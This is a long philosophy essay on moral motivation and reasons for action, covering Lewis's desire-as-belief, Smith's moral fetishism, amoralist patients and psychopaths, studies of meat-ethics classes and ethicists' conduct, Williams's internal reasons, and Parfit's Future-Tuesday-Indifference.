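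Broome says that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his formula. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a draft of Bradley and Stefánsson's paper, quotes his explanation that they differ over what ultimately makes a world good. Humeans think people's desires do, and anti-Humeans deny it. So the formula can't settle which side is right. Williams notes that people may also want an anti-Humean theory to explain, for example, how believing that it is good to give this money to charity moves someone to give it. Broome's formula relies instead on beliefs about how good whole worlds are.

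*A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) argues that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance, and they find that the thesis implies it unless the propositions about how good the world is change content as a person's desires change. So they too end up with something like Hájek and Pettit's shifting "good".

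Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's thesis contains a hidden conditional. On his view, if the thesis is true, your credence that A is good must equal your credence that something good happens, given A. The table above then misrepresents your beliefs, because it treats "this is good" as something that could be true or false whether or not A happens. An example makes this plausible. A well-informed friend tells you, "If they hire Meane, it'll be a mistake." If this only rules out the top row of the original table, your credence that it would be good to hire Meane falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But most people would conclude that hiring Meane would not be good at all, as the conditional reading predicts.

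Lewis had also argued, years earlier, that no proposition's probability can always equal a conditional probability, so there may be no such proposition for you to believe. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from Lewis's proof, and that philosophers dispute it.

### How much the proof excludes

If we grant every step of Lewis's proof, there is no fixed proposition about A's goodness for which a rational person's credence will match her desire for A whatever she learns. As Williams notes, the two could still match at a given moment, but the slightest new information might make them differ. This would be a problem for philosophers who think that an ideally rational person always wants things just as much as she believes them good.

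The proof leaves open the possibility that beliefs produce desires. Darwall says that Roberta, the student who saw the film about textile workers, came to want to help them because she became aware of their suffering. He does not say that the strength of her desire equalled her credence that helping would be good, or that the two had to stay equal whatever she learned next. Most of Hume's opponents, including Nagel and McDowell, make no claim that exact either.

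Some philosophers still identify desires with beliefs. Alex Gregory holds that to desire something is to believe you have a normative reason for it, and he argues that this explains why desires respond to evidence. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, defends a rival view on which a desire is more like a perception of something as valuable. On that view, someone could still want a cigarette she believes to be worthless, much as Plato's stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

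## People who judge and do not act, and students moved by an argument

Lewis's proof was about ideally rational people, whose desires would always match their beliefs about the good. Judgement internalism requires only that a sincere moral judgement bring some motivation, and philosophers are almost evenly divided over whether it must. Michael Smith's main argument for internalism, in *The Moral Problem*, uses the example of a voter who changes her mind.

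### The voter and the fetish

A voter has always supported the libertarians and thinks it right to do so. A friend convinces her by argument that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now want to vote for them and will no longer want to vote for the libertarians. Smith says that motivation reliably follows judgement in this way, and that any theory has to explain why.

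Internalists can say that the motive comes with the judgement. Externalists need a separate desire, and it can't be her desire to vote for the libertarians, because that conflicts with her judgement. Smith concludes that they must say she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. He thinks this is the wrong motive for a good person, because good people care directly about their children, their friends, honesty and justice. Suppose a man can save either his wife or a stranger, and wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right and wants to do what is right. Smith calls this kind of motive a fetish.

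The argument depends on an ambiguity in "she wants to do what is right". *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) explains it with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A man who wants a sloop may want any sloop, or he may want a particular one. Similarly, a woman may want to do whatever turns out to be right, or she may want to do certain things, such as feeding her children, that she also judges right.

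Lillehammer denies that wanting to do whatever is right is a fetish. He imagines a woman who is tired of her husband and meets somebody charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because it would hurt her husband, but at the moment she doesn't care whether he is hurt. She stays faithful because she wants to do what is right. In another case, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and knows the son will go to the gas chamber if he tells the police. The father tells them because it is right. It would be strange to demand that a good father also want, for its own sake, to send his son to his death.

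Smith could agree that the wish to do right is useful in a crisis and still say that it shouldn't be a person's only moral motive. But externalists needn't claim that it is the only one. The voter can love her children directly, and externalists need the wish to do right only to explain what happens when she changes her mind about what is right. Lillehammer points out that the man who saves his wife hasn't changed his mind about anything.

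Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, argues that externalists can often do without this wish even when people change their minds. His example is a woman who thinks it right not to give money to beggars, then comes to think it right to give, and starts wanting to. She may always have wanted to help people in need and have learned only that the beggars won't spend the money on drugs. Or she may have changed her principles, so that she used to think right actions are those that help people look after themselves and now thinks they are those that relieve need. If she already had some desire to relieve need, that desire can now move her to give.

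Strandberg admits that people won't always have a suitable desire in advance. His explanation resembles Sinhababu's account of Roberta, the student who saw the film about textile workers, and it has the same weakness, because often the best evidence for the earlier desire is the change that desire is supposed to explain. Strandberg also reports Alexander Miller's argument that Smith's own theory is open to the charge of fetishism. Miller may be right, because if the voter is moved by the thought that she would want to vote this way if she were fully rational, her motive seems no closer to the people her vote will affect.

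Lillehammer offers externalists a simpler explanation, that moral beliefs often cause new desires directly but people aren't always irrational when this doesn't happen. An externalist who accepts this gives up the Humean theory of motivation. So the voter example bears on whether moral judgement *must* motivate, but it doesn't settle whether reasoning *can* produce a motive, since internalists and externalists can both say that it does.

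Lillehammer also finds Smith's principle too strong. Smith holds that anyone who judges an act right and isn't moved to do it is irrational, however bad the judgement. Suppose a boy has been taught, and believes, that it is right to hit his little brother for crying, but feels no inclination to do it. On Smith's principle the boy is irrational. Smith can reply that the boy is merely incoherent and could fix this by dropping the belief, but that reply makes the principle a weaker guide to what should move him.

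### The amoralist

David Brink and other externalists think they can imagine a counterexample to internalism. This person, called an amoralist, knows that lying is wrong and can explain why, but doesn't care.

Smith answers that the amoralist only appears to make moral judgements. He compares him to a woman blind from birth who has a device that lets her apply colour words without ever making a mistake. She calls tomatoes red, but many people would say that she doesn't fully grasp what "red" means, because she has never seen it. Externalists reply that she could know perfectly well that tomatoes are red. Neither side has an argument here that ought to persuade the other, which is one reason some philosophers went looking for real amoralists.

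### A man who knew what to do

The best-documented candidate is a patient known as EVR. According to *Impaired social response reversal* (2000), he was a successful professional before he developed a tumour in the orbitofrontal region of the brain, behind the eyes. Surgeons removed it, along with part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. He then lost his savings in a bad business venture, could not keep a job, and went through two divorces. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe earlier patients with similar damage whose behaviour and personality changed drastically, though they showed little or no intellectual impairment on standard tests. Doctors had called their condition "pseudopsychopathy".

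In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They asked him to think of ways to resolve social difficulties, predict the consequences of various actions, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. Yet after listing a good set of options in one session, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Other patients showed a similar pattern in experiments with cards. Some packs gave high rewards but lost money overall, while others gave low rewards but made money. Healthy players learned to prefer the low-reward packs, and their skin conductance (a measure of sweating, and so of arousal) rose before they took a card from a losing pack. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing from the losing packs.

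Adina Roskies used such patients against internalism in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003). She argued that they make normal moral judgements but show no sign of being moved by them in their conduct or skin responses. If internalists claim that every moral judgement motivates, she argued, these patients refute them. If they weaken the claim, for example by limiting it to rational people, it is no longer interesting. A follower of Smith should reject the second objection. Humeans commonly deny that indifference to one's own moral judgements is irrational, so the principle that it is irrational can't be trivial.

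In 2006 Michael Cholbi challenged the claim that the patients hold moral beliefs. He argued that we ordinarily judge what people believe partly by what they do, so the patients' lack of motivation is as good a reason to doubt that they hold the beliefs as to doubt that the beliefs motivate. He also suggested that the damage may have impaired their understanding of minds, including their own, making their reports of their beliefs unreliable. Roskies rejected both points in *Patients with ventromedial frontal damage have moral beliefs*, and argued that Cholbi couldn't explain the patients' behaviour without crediting them with such beliefs. She seems to be right about EVR, who learned his moral concepts as a normal child and used them for decades. It would be odd if an operation had removed those concepts but left him able to discuss them so well.

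Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied differently. Roskies (2006) lists them among those who say that such people judge things wrong only in an "inverted commas" sense, R. M. Hare's phrase for meaning only that others call the thing wrong. Kennett and Fine also pointed out that internalism is about a person's judgement of what she herself ought to do, here and now. Saver and Damasio had asked EVR about imaginary people. Nobody has shown that, when he was about to sign a foolish contract, he judged that he ought not to sign and felt no reluctance.

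This seems the best reply, and EVR's own remark supports it. A man who can list the options but doesn't know what to do hasn't judged what to do, so he isn't an example of someone who judges and isn't moved. Most of his disasters were also imprudent rather than immoral. The skin responses help Roskies less than they seem to, because Damasio's group found that patients who had no response while looking passively at disturbing pictures did respond when asked to talk about them. The patients' social understanding may not have been intact either. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a study of 20 patients, found them impaired at interpreting other people's emotional expressions.

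A Humean will say that the damage dulled EVR's desires but left his beliefs intact, so good reasoning no longer moved him to act. A rationalist of Korsgaard's kind will say that it damaged his practical reason, the capacity to get from considerations to a decision. His test results fit both accounts. They count only against the view that being good at talking through moral problems is enough to make a person act well.

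### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths are the other main candidates for real amoralists. Schneider and Koenigs list the marks of psychopathy as shallow emotion, a callous lack of empathy, impulsiveness and irresponsibility. Psychopaths count against internalism if they know that cruelty is wrong and feel nothing against it, but not if they don't really know that it is wrong.

In 1995 James Blair gave ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals a version of a test that psychologists had devised for children. Young children say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. The other offenders drew this distinction and the psychopaths did not. This seemed to support internalism, since people who lacked moral motivation also seemed to lack a moral concept. But the psychopaths unexpectedly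 treated breaches of convention as if they were as serious as moral wrongs. Blair suspected that they were trying to convince the staff that they had reformed.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) redesigned the test to remove this temptation. They told 109 imprisoned offenders in advance that people considered half of the listed acts morally wrong, so nobody could look good by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score no longer predicted how accurately he identified the wrong acts, though a few components of the score did, as did IQ. Maaike Cima and colleagues had found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Julia Marshall and colleagues pooled the research in 2018 and found that psychopathy was only weakly associated with unusual moral judgement.

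So Blair's result, which internalists had relied on, did not hold up under a better test. But the redesigned test asked offenders to pick out the acts that other people condemn, and someone can do that without condemning them himself, which is close to what Hare called the "inverted commas" use of moral words. The studies also didn't measure whether the offenders felt any reluctance to do what they called wrong, and internalism requires only a little. Still, externalists can fairly say that it is becoming hard to describe what internalists think these men don't know.

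These findings, like EVR's, concern whether moral judgement must motivate. Hume would have expected them, because he thought a person could know virtue without conforming their will to it. Kant held that every human being has the capacity to be moved by the moral law, so he would have to say that psychopaths have this capacity but don't use it, or that their illness has suppressed it.

### People who act when told

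Unlike EVR, who did too many things, mostly bad ones, some people with damage deeper in the brain, in the basal ganglia, do almost nothing. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit. In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, Michel Habib describes a retired police officer who never asked for food, even after a day without any, and who ate dishes he used to dislike as contentedly as his old favourites. Another patient was a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning for a short rest and found her in the same place after sunset. Such patients generally carry out instructions properly, although Habib notes that instructions sometimes fail too. When asked what they have been thinking about, they say "nothing". They aren't sad, and many keep their intelligence and memory.

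The most interesting of Habib's patients for philosophers is a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes in the basal ganglia, he had to force himself to get up, saying "I do things just because I ought to". He ate only on principle. Over the next seven years he sometimes taught, and he went to board meetings but never spoke first.

The professor sounds like Kant's philanthropist, who has lost all inclination and acts from duty alone. A rationalist can say his case shows that the thought of what one ought to do can move a man who wants nothing. A Humean can reply that he also described his teaching as a routine, and that habit, or a leftover wish not to let people down, would produce the same behaviour. Neither reply settles the matter. The case is also awkward for Kant because, if duty can move people by itself, it is surprising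 that a man who still knew his duties did so few of them.

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, wanted to know where the link between wanting and doing breaks in these patients. They compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. Everyone squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different sums of money, and won more the harder they squeezed. The experimenters measured skin conductance to see whether the patients reacted to the sums.

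The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the others did, so they weren't too weak to squeeze. Their skin also reacted to the money as much as the others' did. But unlike the people with Parkinson's disease, they squeezed no harder for a large sum than for a small one.

This bears on how people come to have motives at all, not on moral judgement, and it seems to be a problem for the simplest Humean picture, in which a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it are enough for action. These patients seemed to care about the money and presumably understood the rules, yet the money made no difference to their effort. Korsgaard's woman with the bad tooth, who wants to save it and doesn't ring the dentist, is a milder case. Humeans have a good answer. On their view a desire is a state that *disposes* someone to act, so patients who aren't disposed to squeeze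 harder for more money don't want more money in the relevant sense, whatever their skin response. The drawback is that being stirred by a prospect then isn't the same as wanting it, whereas Sinhababu had counted pleasure at a prospect as evidence of desire.

Their obedience is harder to interpret. If they want nothing, a Humean must explain why they squeeze when told to. Most likely, they have a faint wish to cooperate, which an instruction is enough to trigger. A rationalist may say that they see a reason to do as the experimenter asks. Or following an instruction in a laboratory may require much less than either philosopher supposes.

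Other experiments suggest that the link broken in these patients doesn't ordinarily depend on reasoning. *How the brain translates money into force* reports that healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums even when the sums are shown in a way that leaves them unable to say how much is at stake. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied one very apathetic patient with damage to both sides of the basal ganglia. Tests of his eye movements showed that rewards hardly affected him, and dopamine treatment reversed this. A drug that restores a person's interest in rewards doesn't give him a reason to be interested in them. Hume would have said much the same, but a rationalist can agree that reasoning needs a working brain.

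### An argument about meat

Patients can show that good reasoning isn't always enough for action. Testing whether an argument can change what healthy people do requires presenting one and then observing their behaviour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the direct evidence on university teaching and found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of charitable giving whose data he could re-analyse. They suggested no overall effect, but they were too few to support much of a conclusion.

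Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran a larger test with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read an article by James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute film. Singer, well known for his arguments against eating meat, and Cokelet expected these students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

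Schwitzgebel was wrong. The university's dining cards provided 13,642 receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity groups. The fall seems to have lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students eating somewhat less meat, but the receipts showed only one clear convert to vegetarianism.

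The study had some weak points. The experimenters could not assign students fully at random. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught the meat sessions were vegetarians. A second measure showed no effect. Among the students who used a free $10 meal voucher, about 10 per cent in each group bought something without meat. But only a third of the vouchers were used, so this test could easily have missed an effect.

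Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) ran a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, in which 730 students read the same article but only about half were shown the film. This time most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 students who had not taken the courses. The table gives the percentage of purchases in each study that contained meat.

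| Group | All purchases, before and after | $4.99 or more, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 study, meat ethics | 28.1 → 24.8 | 51.6 → 45.3 |
| 2020 study, charity | 27.9 → 28.7 | 51.6 → 51.9 |
| Follow-up, article and film | 29.6 → 20.9 | 51.4 → 36.7 |
| Follow-up, article without film | 29.8 → 25.1 | 50.0 → 46.8 |
| Follow-up, no class | 30.7 → 30.4 | 52.0 → 53.0 |

Together the studies make it likely that the classes changed what students bought. In a separate study, Jalil and colleagues found something similar when they taught 215 economics students at Occidental College, also in California, about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of the students' meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

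It is less clear that the argument caused the change. Students who didn't see the film changed their opinions as much as those who did, but the evidence that they bought less meat is weaker. The drop in their larger purchases was too small to distinguish from chance. Posidonius thought that argument reaches the unreasoning side of the soul only through images, so he would have expected the film to matter. The results are in the direction he would have expected, but the follow-up had too few students to show that the film made a difference. Students may also have been influenced by what their classmates thought.

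If the argument worked by convincing people, those it convinced should have changed the most. In the 2020 study, 43 per cent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29 per cent in the charity groups. But how strongly students agreed was only weakly related to how much meat they bought afterwards (a correlation of −0.13, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect one). The real connection may be stronger, because a few dozen receipts are a rough guide to a person's diet. In the follow-up, after the class, students who thought eating such meat unethical bought meat in 35 per cent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 per cent for the rest.

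A moderate internalist would expect roughly that gap, since on that view the judgement brings some motivation but appetite often outweighs that motivation. An externalist can say that people who already cared about animals were more willing to call eating them unethical.

A Humean will treat the students as Sinhababu treats Roberta, and say that nearly all of them already wanted animals not to suffer and learned from Rachels that their lunch was making animals suffer. A rationalist will say that reasoning gave them a new motive, because they came to see the suffering as a reason to eat something else. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would have needed to know what each student cared about beforehand, but they asked only about opinions and plans. The classes do refute the cruder view that moral discussion never changes what people do. The results don't settle whether a student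 who dismissed the article and ordered a burger had a reason not to, because that is a question about normative reasons and the receipts show only what students bought.

### How ethicists behave

One class can change what students eat, but ethicists, who spend their careers on moral arguments, may behave no better than other professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving blood, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, answering students' emails and giving to charity. They could check some of the answers against records. The ethicists held stricter views than the others on some points, such as vegetarianism and charity, but they did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on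 any of the eight.

Earlier studies by Schwitzgebel, Rust and others had similar results. Most philosophers who rated their colleagues at a conference judged ethicists morally no better than specialists in metaphysics and epistemology. Ethicists were no more likely to vote than other professors. Ethics books go missing from university libraries more often than other philosophy books, though it is hard to know who takes them. As a modest exception, environmental ethicists left less rubbish in their conference rooms.

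Schwitzgebel and Rust offer several explanations. Moral reflection may not affect people's opinions or conduct. It may help them justify what they already do. Or it may lead them to moral truths that they then fail to act on. Ethicists' stricter opinions count against the idea that reflection has no effect, unless people with stricter opinions are more likely to become ethicists. They also fit badly with the idea that reflection mainly supplies excuses, because an ethicist looking for an excuse to eat meat would be unlikely to conclude that eating it is wrong.

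Ethicists, then, are a large group who judge more strictly than their colleagues and behave about the same. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that moral judgements usually motivate people strongly, but not for an internalist who claims only that they provide a faint motive. A Humean will say that ethicists have learned more about what is right without coming to want it more. A rationalist such as Kant can answer that he never claimed that studying duty makes people dutiful, since he thought anybody could recognise their duty without philosophy.

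Other explanations have little to do with reason. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think that people's moral conduct depends heavily on what those around them do, and ethicists work among the same colleagues as other professors. Eddy Nahmias has suggested that ethicists may have changed as undergraduates, when they first met the arguments. If he is right, the findings about the Riverside students and their professors don't conflict, but nobody has yet followed a class of students for long enough to find out.

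## Williams's Owen Wingrave and whether reasons depend on what one already wants

On Bernard Williams's view in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), whether a student at Riverside had a reason to eat less meat depends on her own motives. Williams distinguished two ways to read a sentence like "She has a reason to skip the burger." On the internal reading, it is true only if skipping the burger would serve some motive she has. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams thought that only internal claims about normative reasons are ever true.

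### Petrol and tonic

Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, we can explain his action just as we would if it had been gin. Yet it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol. Williams therefore says that a motive gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he wrongly believes the action would serve it. The man acts rationally, given what he believes, but he only thinks he has a reason to drink the stuff.

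People can also have reasons they don't know about. Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin presumably doesn't want to poison himself, so he has a reason to leave the glass alone. An internal reason is therefore not just whatever moves someone.

Williams calls the collection of a person's motives the "subjective motivational set". He accepts calling everything in it a desire, but warns that the word is misleading because the set also includes loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to value things. Many of these concern other people.

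Williams takes an equally broad view of deliberation. Someone with several aims may work out how to fit them all in by doing one before another, or decide which matters most when they conflict. A couple who want an entertaining evening have to decide what would make for one. Deliberation can also involve imagination, which may remove a desire or create one. A man who has always wanted to live in the country may lose the wish once he pictures the drive home in February in detail. Williams (1995) later wrote in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it by a "sound deliberative route" from the motives he already has.

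Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, explains how people's reasons can depend on their motives without their having to consult those motives before helping anybody. A woman who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration doesn't think that her caring about this is what makes it a reason for her. But if she didn't care, the belief would not strike her as a reason. Queloz compares this with the way people need eyes to see, though their eyes do not appear in what they see.

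The view has at least one uncomfortable result. Suppose a man needs medicine, has no false beliefs about it, and could not come to care about his health however well he deliberated. Williams accepts that this man has no internal reason to take it. He adds that we rarely know all this about anyone, and that people who insist the man has a reason often suspect that he wants to get well at some level.

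### The Wingraves' claim on Owen

In a story by Henry James, which Benjamin Britten made into an opera, Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams imagines the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to join, and refusing to withdraw the claim on learning that nothing in Owen's motives could lead him to enlist. They must then mean it externally. Williams argues roughly as follows that no such claim is true:

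1. If something is a reason for a person to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. An external reason is supposed to exist whatever the person's motives are, so its existence alone can't explain any action. He would have to believe in it.
3. Owen has no motive to enlist. If believing that he has a reason would move him, then coming to believe it must give him a new motive.
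4. He must also come to believe it by considering the matter correctly. If a rousing speech from his grandfather won him over, that would not show that the family had been right. So the claim implies that Owen would acquire the motive if he deliberated rationally.
5. Deliberation has to start from motives Owen already has. If it could lead from them to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along.
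6. If it couldn't, the claim that rational deliberation would move him is false, and so is the family's claim.

An opponent may object that any rational person is disposed to do whatever he believes he has reason to do, so Owen would want to enlist once he believed his family's claim that he has reason to. Williams replies that this doesn't explain what Owen would then believe. If the belief is that rational deliberation would lead him to enlist, we still need to know how that could be true.

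The example makes Williams's view look easier to defend than it is. Most people who believe in external reasons would agree that Owen has no reason to enlist, because they don't think family pride is a good reason for anyone to become a soldier. A man indifferent to someone else's pain is a harder test of the view.

### Conversion

John McDowell, in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), objected to step 4. He agreed that a person who comes to believe in an external reason must come to see things correctly, but denied that this has to happen through deliberation. It may take a better upbringing, or something like a conversion. Suppose a man grew up in a household that mocked weakness, and sees nothing in his neighbour's grief that calls for a visit. No amount of reasoning from his present motives would change this. Years later, after a loss of his own, he sees that he ought to have gone.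 He would naturally say that he had a reason to go at the time and couldn't see it.

If his grandfather's speech turned Owen into a keen soldier, he too might say that the reason had been there all along. Converts' accounts of their past are therefore poor evidence, and McDowell needs some way to tell conversions that open a person's eyes from those that don't. He relies on how a virtuous person would see the situation. According to Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, Williams later accepted McDowell's criticism that he had made too much of the word "irrational". But he still insisted that a claim about a man's reasons should be about him in particular, and not just apply a general judgement about how people should behave.

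Defenders of McDowell can reply that Williams also judges people by standards they may not meet. He corrects the gin drinker's mistake about the petrol, so it is not obvious why he shouldn't correct the neighbour's blindness to grief. Williams answered that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting the facts right, but not necessarily in being good.

That difference is real, but it may not be enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the objection, a husband who would much rather not know that his wife is unfaithful still has a reason to believe it when the evidence is plain. If reasons for belief don't depend on what people want, it looks arbitrary to say that reasons for action must. Internalists can answer that belief by its nature aims at truth, while actions aim at whatever the person wants. Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*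 examines newer arguments for internalism, including some based on this analogy, and concludes that none gives sufficient reason to accept internalism.

### Reasons that disappear when you find them

Elijah Millgram challenged step 1 in 1996 with an example that Robertson (2019) quotes at length in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*. Archie can tell that his life is going badly, but he is too insensitive to see why. He has a reason to stay away from an acquaintance's funeral, because he would upset the mourners, but he can't appreciate this reason. If he could think "I had better stay away; if I go, I'll only make things worse", he would be sensitive enough to go. So he has a reason that he could never act on.

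Archie could get round this if a friend told him that he upsets people at funerals. He could believe her without understanding what he does wrong, much as a colour-blind man can learn that his tie clashes with his shirt. If he cares at all about the mourners, or about how his own life is going, he could then stay at home for that reason. To rule this out, Millgram would have to make Archie too insensitive to take in even what she tells him. Williams could then deny that Archie has the reason to stay at home, although it would still be better if he did.

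Mark Schroeder's example is harder to answer. Nate loves surprise parties but can't stand them if the surprise fails. Friends are waiting in his living room to surprise him, and his love of surprises seems to give him a reason to go in, as an internalist would expect. But he cannot act on that reason, because it disappears if anyone tells him about the party. Schroeder accepts that reasons depend on desires, and concludes that they need not be able to motivate.

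Becoming fully rational can remove a reason in the same way. In a case that Michael Smith takes from Gary Watson, a man who has lost at squash is so angry that he might hit the winner in the face with his racquet if he crossed the court to shake hands. He has a reason to stay where he is, but a fully rational player would not, because he would not be so angry. Williams used a point of this kind against McDowell, since people often have reasons to act that they would lose if they became perfectly virtuous. Williams's own view fits the squash player's case better, because the player can know about his temper and, reasoning from his present motivations, decide not to cross the court.

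Smith's solution is to ask what a fully rational version of the person would want the actual person to do. A calm player would want his angry self to keep away, a sensitive Archie would want his insensitive self to stay at home, and a Nate who knew about the party would want the Nate who didn't to walk in. This gives the right answer in each case, but it requires giving up step 1, because Nate still can't act for the reason. An internalist who accepts this solution can still say that reasons depend on motives, but can no longer use Williams's argument to show it.

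### Blaming a man who doesn't care

Most people would blame a man for neglecting his wife even if nothing in him inclined him to care about her. Blaming him seems to imply that he had a reason to treat her better, and this would have to be an external reason. Williams raised this objection himself in a passage that the legal philosopher John Gardner quotes.

Williams answered that blame can help create the reason it appeals to, which he called a "proleptic mechanism". The husband may not care about his wife, but he may want other people to respect him. When people he respects blame him, they give him a motive to treat her better, and so an internal reason he would otherwise have lacked. Bagley, in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, adds that it may be indeterminate how far the husband already had the reason, because he could deliberate soundly from his present attitudes to any of several conclusions.

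This is a believable account of how blame often works, but it seems to justify blame by its effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many philosophers think that blame is appropriate only if the person deserves it, whether or not it influences him. The account also has trouble with a husband who doesn't care what anyone thinks of him. *Blame Without Reasons* (Ng 2022) argues that this limit on whom we can blame conflicts with our everyday understanding of blame, which covers such men.

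Williams thought we could still say plenty to a cruel man. We can tell him that he is cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and that things would be a lot nicer if he changed, and all of this may be true. In Williams's view, we go wrong only if we add that the man has a reason to change whatever his motives are, because this suggests that he is being irrational, and that suggestion is "bluff". Some will feel that little is lost, since "cruel" is a worse thing to call a man than "irrational". But anyone who thinks that people always have a reason not to act wrongly must either reject Williams's view or accept that what is wrong for a person depends on his motives. Philippa Foot had already suggested in 1972 that an act could be wrong without giving everyone a reason to avoid it.

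### How much of Hume the argument needs

Commentators have often read Williams as arguing that reasons must be able to motivate, that only desires motivate, and that reasons therefore depend on desires. Finlay shows that this reading hides two ambiguities. The motivational set may contain only states that resemble desires, or it may contain any disposition to be moved. And saying that a reason "can" motivate someone may mean that it would do so if he were ideally rational, or only that it would do so if he deliberated soundly. The combinations give four arguments, each with a different weakness:

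| A reason must be able to move the person... | If the set holds only desire-like states | If the set holds any disposition |
|---|---|---|
| if he were ideally rational | assumes that being rational never requires a desire he lacks | allows Kantian reasons, if every rational person has the disposition to act on them |
| if he deliberated soundly | needs the Humean theory of motivation | assumes in its first step nearly everything it sets out to prove |

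Even the version that uses the Humean theory needs more than the claim that every action involves a desire. To rule out cases like Darwall's example of Roberta, Williams would also need something like Sinhababu's "Desire Out? Desire In!"

There is good evidence that Williams did not mean to rely on the Humean theory. He rejected the simple model on which every reason serves a desire, allowed that believing something to be a reason can motivate, and later wrote that he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard's paper on scepticism about practical reason. If she is right about what all rational beings share, moral reasons are internal. Because his view allows for this, it is hard to refute but also less of a threat to his opponents. Derek Parfit, who believed in external reasons, remarked that nobody on his side would mind conceding that if deliberation moves a person, he must already have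 been capable of being moved by it.

Finlay suggests that Williams was offering an account of what the word "reason" means. On this reading, to call the family tradition a reason for Owen to enlist is to say that it would explain his enlisting if he deliberated soundly. Suppose Owen comes to believe that the tradition is a reason, and this belief moves him to enlist. The belief then explains what he does, but the tradition by itself still doesn't move him, so the belief is false. This version of the argument doesn't rely on the Humean theory, and it fits what Williams wrote better than the usual one. But an opponent can reject the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a reason might instead explain why enlisting would be good. If enlisting were good, the tradition could explain why, even if Owen felt nothing.

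To conclude that some people have no reason to be kind, Williams must also claim that some people could deliberate soundly from what they already care about and still not come to care about others. Korsgaard said Humeans must first defend this doubt about what reason requires. The doubt may hardly matter for someone like Tom, who read about diesel exhaust and shrugged. Williams counted imagination as part of deliberation, so if picturing a child on his street struggling for breath would make Tom care, he already has an internal reason to sell his car.

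## Parfit's Future Tuesdays and whether some desires are irrational in themselves

For Williams, a person's reasons depend on what he could come to want by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that theories of this kind were too permissive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit called this Future-Tuesday-Indifference, and Nick Bostrom later discussed it in an argument about the goals of machines.

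### The dentist's appointment

Suppose it is Sunday and this man needs a tooth out. On Monday the dentist can numb his jaw, and he will feel a mild ache. He books the appointment for Tuesday, when there will be no anaesthetic and he will be in agony for an hour.

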